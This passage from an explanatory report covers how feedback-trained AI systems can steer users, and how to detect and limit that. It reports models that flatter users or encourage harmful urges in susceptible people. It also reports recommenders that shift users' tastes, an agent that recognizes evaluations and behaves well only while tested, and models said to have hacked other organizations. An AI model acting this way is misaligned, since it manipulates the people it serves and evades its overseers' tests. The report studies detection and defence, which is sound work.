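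Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a short profile of the user before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update, as OpenAI suspected.

### Why live feedback may be different

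These three studies are good evidence against blaming sycophancy in general on preference training, but they don't settle what happens when a company trains on its own users' reactions. The open models learned from fixed datasets, usually with no information about the annotators. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model without that information can only learn what works on people in general. A chatbot trained on its users' feedback also has access to who gave each rating, what they had said before and possibly saved memories about them. It would need this information to single out the susceptible 2%.

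The Meta and OpenAI cases also concern a change to a finished chatbot. Base models may well defer to users already, but this can't explain why Meta's model became more cheerful and said goodbye four times as often when Meta gave hearts more weight in training. Its three models had the same starting point and training apart from that weight. The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once.

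The Chatbot Arena votes are the closest to live feedback of the data in the three studies. They suggest that users reward agreement with some bad moral claims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the votes. Running the same sycophancy benchmark on Meta's three models would be a more direct test, because it would show how training on hearts affected sycophancy. Han and colleagues report scores for helpfulness and safety, but none for sycophancy.

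## How can unintended steering be detected and limited?

A system can mispredict how people respond, or it can predict their responses accurately and use those predictions in ways nobody wanted. Few remedies help with both problems. Better data, for example, makes the predictions more accurate but also makes the system better at steering people.

### Randomizing a small share of decisions

A company can prevent hidden causes from biasing part of its log by making some decisions at random and recording the probabilities it used. The reminder app's log seemed to show that reminders cut the return rate from 64% to 40%, when they really raise it from 47.5% to 55%. If the app has a million users and flips a coin for a random 1% of them, about 5,000 get a reminder and 5,000 don't. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate of the true effect, 7.5 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The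 other 990,000 records give a far more precise estimate, but it would still wrongly show a drop of about 24 points.

Randomizing reminders for 1% of users loses only about 75 returns out of 520,000. Under the existing policy, 52% of users return, compared with 51.25% if coin flips decided who got reminders. The existing policy does better because it sends more reminders to lapsing users, who benefit more from them. If the company learns from the result and reminds everybody, it gains about 30,000 returns.

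A 1% random share is too small to reveal much about rare groups. If 2% of users are unusually susceptible to some message, a random share of 10,000 users contains only about 200 of them, and the standard error for that group is about 7 percentage points. The share is also too small to cover most long sequences of messages. With five kinds of message and one message a day for ten days, 10,000 users who got random messages throughout would cover at most 0.1% of the possible sequences.

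Randomizing also doesn't improve the reward. If alarming notifications get more opens, an app rewarded for opens will learn this faster from randomized data.

The risk of random choice to users depends on the options. Choosing at random among five ordinary reminders is harmless, but a therapy chatbot shouldn't pick its reply at random when somebody mentions suicide. A company can randomize only among options it would be willing to give anyone, as YouTube did, but then it learns nothing about the others.

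Consent is a harder problem. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts to see whether their own posts would change. When the results came out in 2014, many people objected that nobody had asked the users. Facebook's ordinary ranking also changed what people saw without asking them, but there was more reason to object to the experiment because it set out to affect their moods. Randomly choosing whether to send someone a reminder doesn't do that. Asking users to opt in would be more respectful, though those who agree may respond differently from everyone else.

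### Withholding reward for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to stop a system from earning reward by changing what they call *delicate* things about a person. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its users should have.

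The method starts from a causal graph, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. For a recommender, one arrow runs from the recommendation to today's click. Others run to the user's loyalty (how often they come back) and to their tastes. Loyalty and tastes both have arrows to later clicks, and loyalty also affects tastes, because people who visit more see more. Ordinary training over a long horizon gives the system credit for clicks that arrive along any of these paths. A *path-specific objective* cuts the arrows into tastes when it calculates the reward:

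ordinary reward = U(a, Zₐ)

path-specific reward = U(a, Z_ā)

a is the recommendation and ā is a default recommendation. Zₐ and Z_ā are the tastes the user would have after each, and U is the total reward.

In the earlier example, a long-horizon system shows political videos to a user who prefers cooking, because the user's growing interest in politics brings in more clicks over 100 recommendations (about 56, against 40 for cooking). Suppose the system instead calculates clicks as if the user's tastes will stay the same. The user currently clicks on only 20% of political videos, so the system expects 20 clicks from politics and 40 from cooking, and it shows cooking. If an election later raises the user's click rate for political videos to 50%, the system recalculates and switches to politics. A penalty on preference shifts, by contrast, can discourage a system from following a change it didn't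 cause.

The system can still take advantage of changes it causes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a toy environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while the path-specific agent takes the long one. But when the researchers made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

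They consider this kind of adaptation desirable in many cases, but it is less reassuring in a recommender that experiments constantly, because each accidental change in users' tastes becomes the starting point for its next calculation.

The researchers also tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, where seeing a topic always makes a user more interested in it. They protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, on the assumption that it is fine to earn loyalty through good service. They compared three ways of filling in the protected tastes:

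- keep them as they were at the start
- simulate how they would develop with random recommendations
- assume that each user's favorite topic slowly becomes more of a favorite

All three methods reduced the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Swapping learners between environments reduced drift at first but increased it in the end, because it made the recommender more accurate.

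Tastes still drifted with every method, and even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive to change people protects them only if the system's side effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They give the example of a user who would be radicalized by the content that interests them most. A system with no incentive to radicalize this user would still do so by recommending that content.

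Someone also has to decide which changes a system may make in people, a decision the researchers call ethically complicated. An AI math tutor, for example, has to change what its students believe about fractions. Perhaps it should also be allowed to make them like math more, but a company could use the same argument to justify making people like its app more.

Estimating the reward is hard too. Once a plan has more than one step, even a perfect experiment can't measure a path-specific effect. Suppose a political video brings a user back tomorrow, and that visit both earns a click and deepens the user's interest in politics. The reward has to count the click and leave out the deeper interest. Calculating it therefore requires predicting what the user would do if the visit had happened but their interest in politics were what it would have been without the visit. A simulator can calculate this,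 but the result is only as accurate as its model of the user. The designers also need a measure of the protected tastes or beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

Finally, the method doesn't stop a system from exploiting traits people already have. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiments liked harmful encouragement from the start, so the system would still have been rewarded for providing it even if their tastes had been protected from change.

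### Testing for influence before release

Tests before release mostly measure how well a system performs. To measure how it influences people, a company has to compare what they believe or do after using it with what they would have believed or done after using something else. For a chatbot trained on user ratings, a good comparison is the same model trained without them. Testers could ask people how sure they are about a decision, let them discuss it with one of the two models, and ask again. If people who talked to the rating-trained model become more confident but know no more about the risks, the model has probably learned something undesirable from training on ratings.

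If a chatbot encourages harmful urges only in a susceptible 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users will usually include just one to three of them, and their conversations might look like glitches. In 13% of such samples, there will be none. A test with 100 susceptible users would reveal the problem.

Testers don't always know which users are susceptible. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the only sign of susceptibility was the user's favorite color. A more general test is to repeat a request with one detail about the user changed and check whether the advice changes. Nobody can try every detail, but the groups whose ratings rose most during training are a sensible place to start.

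Influence that builds up over weeks is even harder to test. Simulated users can talk for thousands of turns in an afternoon, but the ones available so far are more cooperative than people. Volunteers are more realistic, but testing with them takes weeks, and they may not include anyone who is lonely or in crisis. A model may also behave well only during tests. One example of a deceptive technique in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is a system that learns to recognize an evaluation, stops its undesired behavior and resumes it afterward. Tests that start from real conversations are harder for a model to recognize.

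Cautious offline reinforcement learning and filters that use another model as a judge reduce the need for such tests, but harmful behavior can get past both. Tests also have to cover the relevant behavior, and OpenAI had no tests for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

### Auditing reward schedules

An outside auditor may have only records of what people did and what rewards they got. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, propose a way to tell from such records whether somebody is using rewards to steer people covertly. They studied two laboratory tasks of the kind Dezfouli and colleagues used, choosing between two options and holding back a habitual key press. The audit has three steps:

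1. Fit a very small neural network, with four hidden units, to a user's choices and rewards.
2. Find the network's *fixed point* for one option without a reward. This is where its preference would settle if the user kept choosing that option and never got anything for it.
3. Compare the fixed point with those of people nobody was trying to steer, and flag the user if it lies outside the normal range.

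In the choice task, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under a schedule that a reinforcement-learning system had designed to steer people. The change of sign apparently means that unrewarded choices left people favoring the other side under this schedule. In the key-press task, the fixed point for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.013).

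These results show that steered and unsteered people differ as groups, but not how often the audit would be wrong about a particular user. The paper's abstract gives no rates of false alarms or missed cases. If the normal range covers 95% of unsteered people, the audit would wrongly flag 50,000 of a harmless app's million users. An auditor would do better to check whether the share of flagged users is well above 5%, though an innocent change in the rewards, such as a sale, could also cause that.

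George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point under ordinary rewards predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60, which would account for about 36% of the variation. If they measured susceptibility as the change from that earlier fixed point, some of the correlation is probably regression to the mean, because people whose first measurement is low by chance will tend to show a larger rise. If the prediction is reliable, companies could use it to protect susceptible people or to target them.

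The audit is designed for systems that control when people get rewards. It wouldn't detect a chatbot that flatters people or an ad that makes a false claim. It also needs a reference group that nobody is steering, which a commercial app may not have unless it randomizes some of its rewards.

### Holdout groups and delayed questions

In a *long-running holdout*, a company keeps a small random group of users on an old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. Ordinary A/B tests compare each update with the version just before it, so they can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each of 20 updates lowers the share of users who say the app is worth their time by 0.2 percentage points. Each test might miss a change that small, but the holdout would show a difference of 4 points.

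A holdout also captures slow learning, such as Google's users becoming less willing to click on ads. But detecting small effects takes many people. Stray and colleagues' feed rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The old version may have been steering people too, and people in the holdout still see posts written by people outside it. If the new version drives unhappy users away, those who remain will look more satisfied, so the company has to count the departures as well. With a plain holdout, the company also can't tell which update caused a difference. To find out, it could give one group every update except a new reward signal.

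The choice of outcome matters as much as the length of the test. If a system has learned to steer people into clicking, a holdout that measures clicks will make the new version look better. The company also needs to know whether people endorse the result on reflection, so it could ask them a week later whether they're glad they watched the video, or how the chatbot's advice turned out.

Engagement can differ from what users say they prefer. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the algorithm chose tweets by predicted engagement, but users said they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in a chronological feed.

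Delayed answers have their own biases. Many people ignore surveys, and people whose tastes have changed will judge the result by their new tastes. Someone who has enjoyed months of flattery may sincerely recommend it. If the company trains on the answers, the system may learn to get favorable answers without serving people better, as can happen with thumbs-up ratings. The company should therefore keep at least one measure out of training.

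### What EU law forbids

Companies have little commercial reason to look for steering that raises their revenue. The European Union's AI Act gives them a legal one. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems, and according to the European Commission, a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
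3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm.

Despite the word "purposefully", the ban doesn't require human intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behavior, and that legislators deliberately broadened it to include systems that have this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback.

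One of their examples closely resembles the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A company builds a chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and the company hasn't taken suitable precautions.

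The exception for "merely incidental" behavior may cover a chatbot that sometimes makes up facts, if the company warns users and has appropriate safeguards. The guidelines don't define the exception's exact limits, but they seem to depend partly on whether training rewarded the behavior. If a chatbot learned to flatter users because flattery earned thumbs-up ratings, that looks more like gaming feedback than occasionally making up facts.

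The bans probably don't cover most of the deployed systems described in earlier sections, because they require significant harm. Nobody has shown that Meta's cheerful chatbot seriously harmed its users, and a shift of two degrees in how warmly people feel toward the other party is unlikely to count as significant harm. Regulators can consider how many people a system affects and whether harm builds up over time, but the effect on individuals must still be significant. The European Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

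Ordinary persuasion stays legal, and the guidelines give the example of a recommender that is open about how it works and gives users control. But under the guidelines, it is manipulation for a seller to secretly read customers' emotions so it can offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. One example in the guidelines is a game that studies each child's behavior and gives unpredictable rewards on an addictive schedule. The ban doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting loneliness may violate the first ban.

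*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, that the guidelines aren't binding, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can file a complaint. To prove a violation, an authority would have to show a likely effect on behavior, and the best evidence would often be the randomized logs and holdouts that only the company can produce.

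The EU has also been expanding its oversight of large AI models. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office in Brussels was adding 38 people and that the risks it covers include "harmful manipulation". Draft rules from October would allow six kinds of investigative step to each restart the five-year period in which the office can impose fines, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

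Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of these powers, which followed disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had hacked into other organizations. Because the case concerns hacking, it is unlikely to settle how the law treats a chatbot that learns to manipulate its users.

The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, addresses emotional dependence more directly. As Roeingh (2026) describes it in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the Act would require AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and this rule would also cover general-purpose chatbots. Unlike Article 5, it targets the design of the interaction before anyone has shown significant harm.

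Roeingh asks how a company can test for harm that may appear only over time. A long-running holdout could measure it, but some children would have to keep using the suspect features while the company waited for the result.
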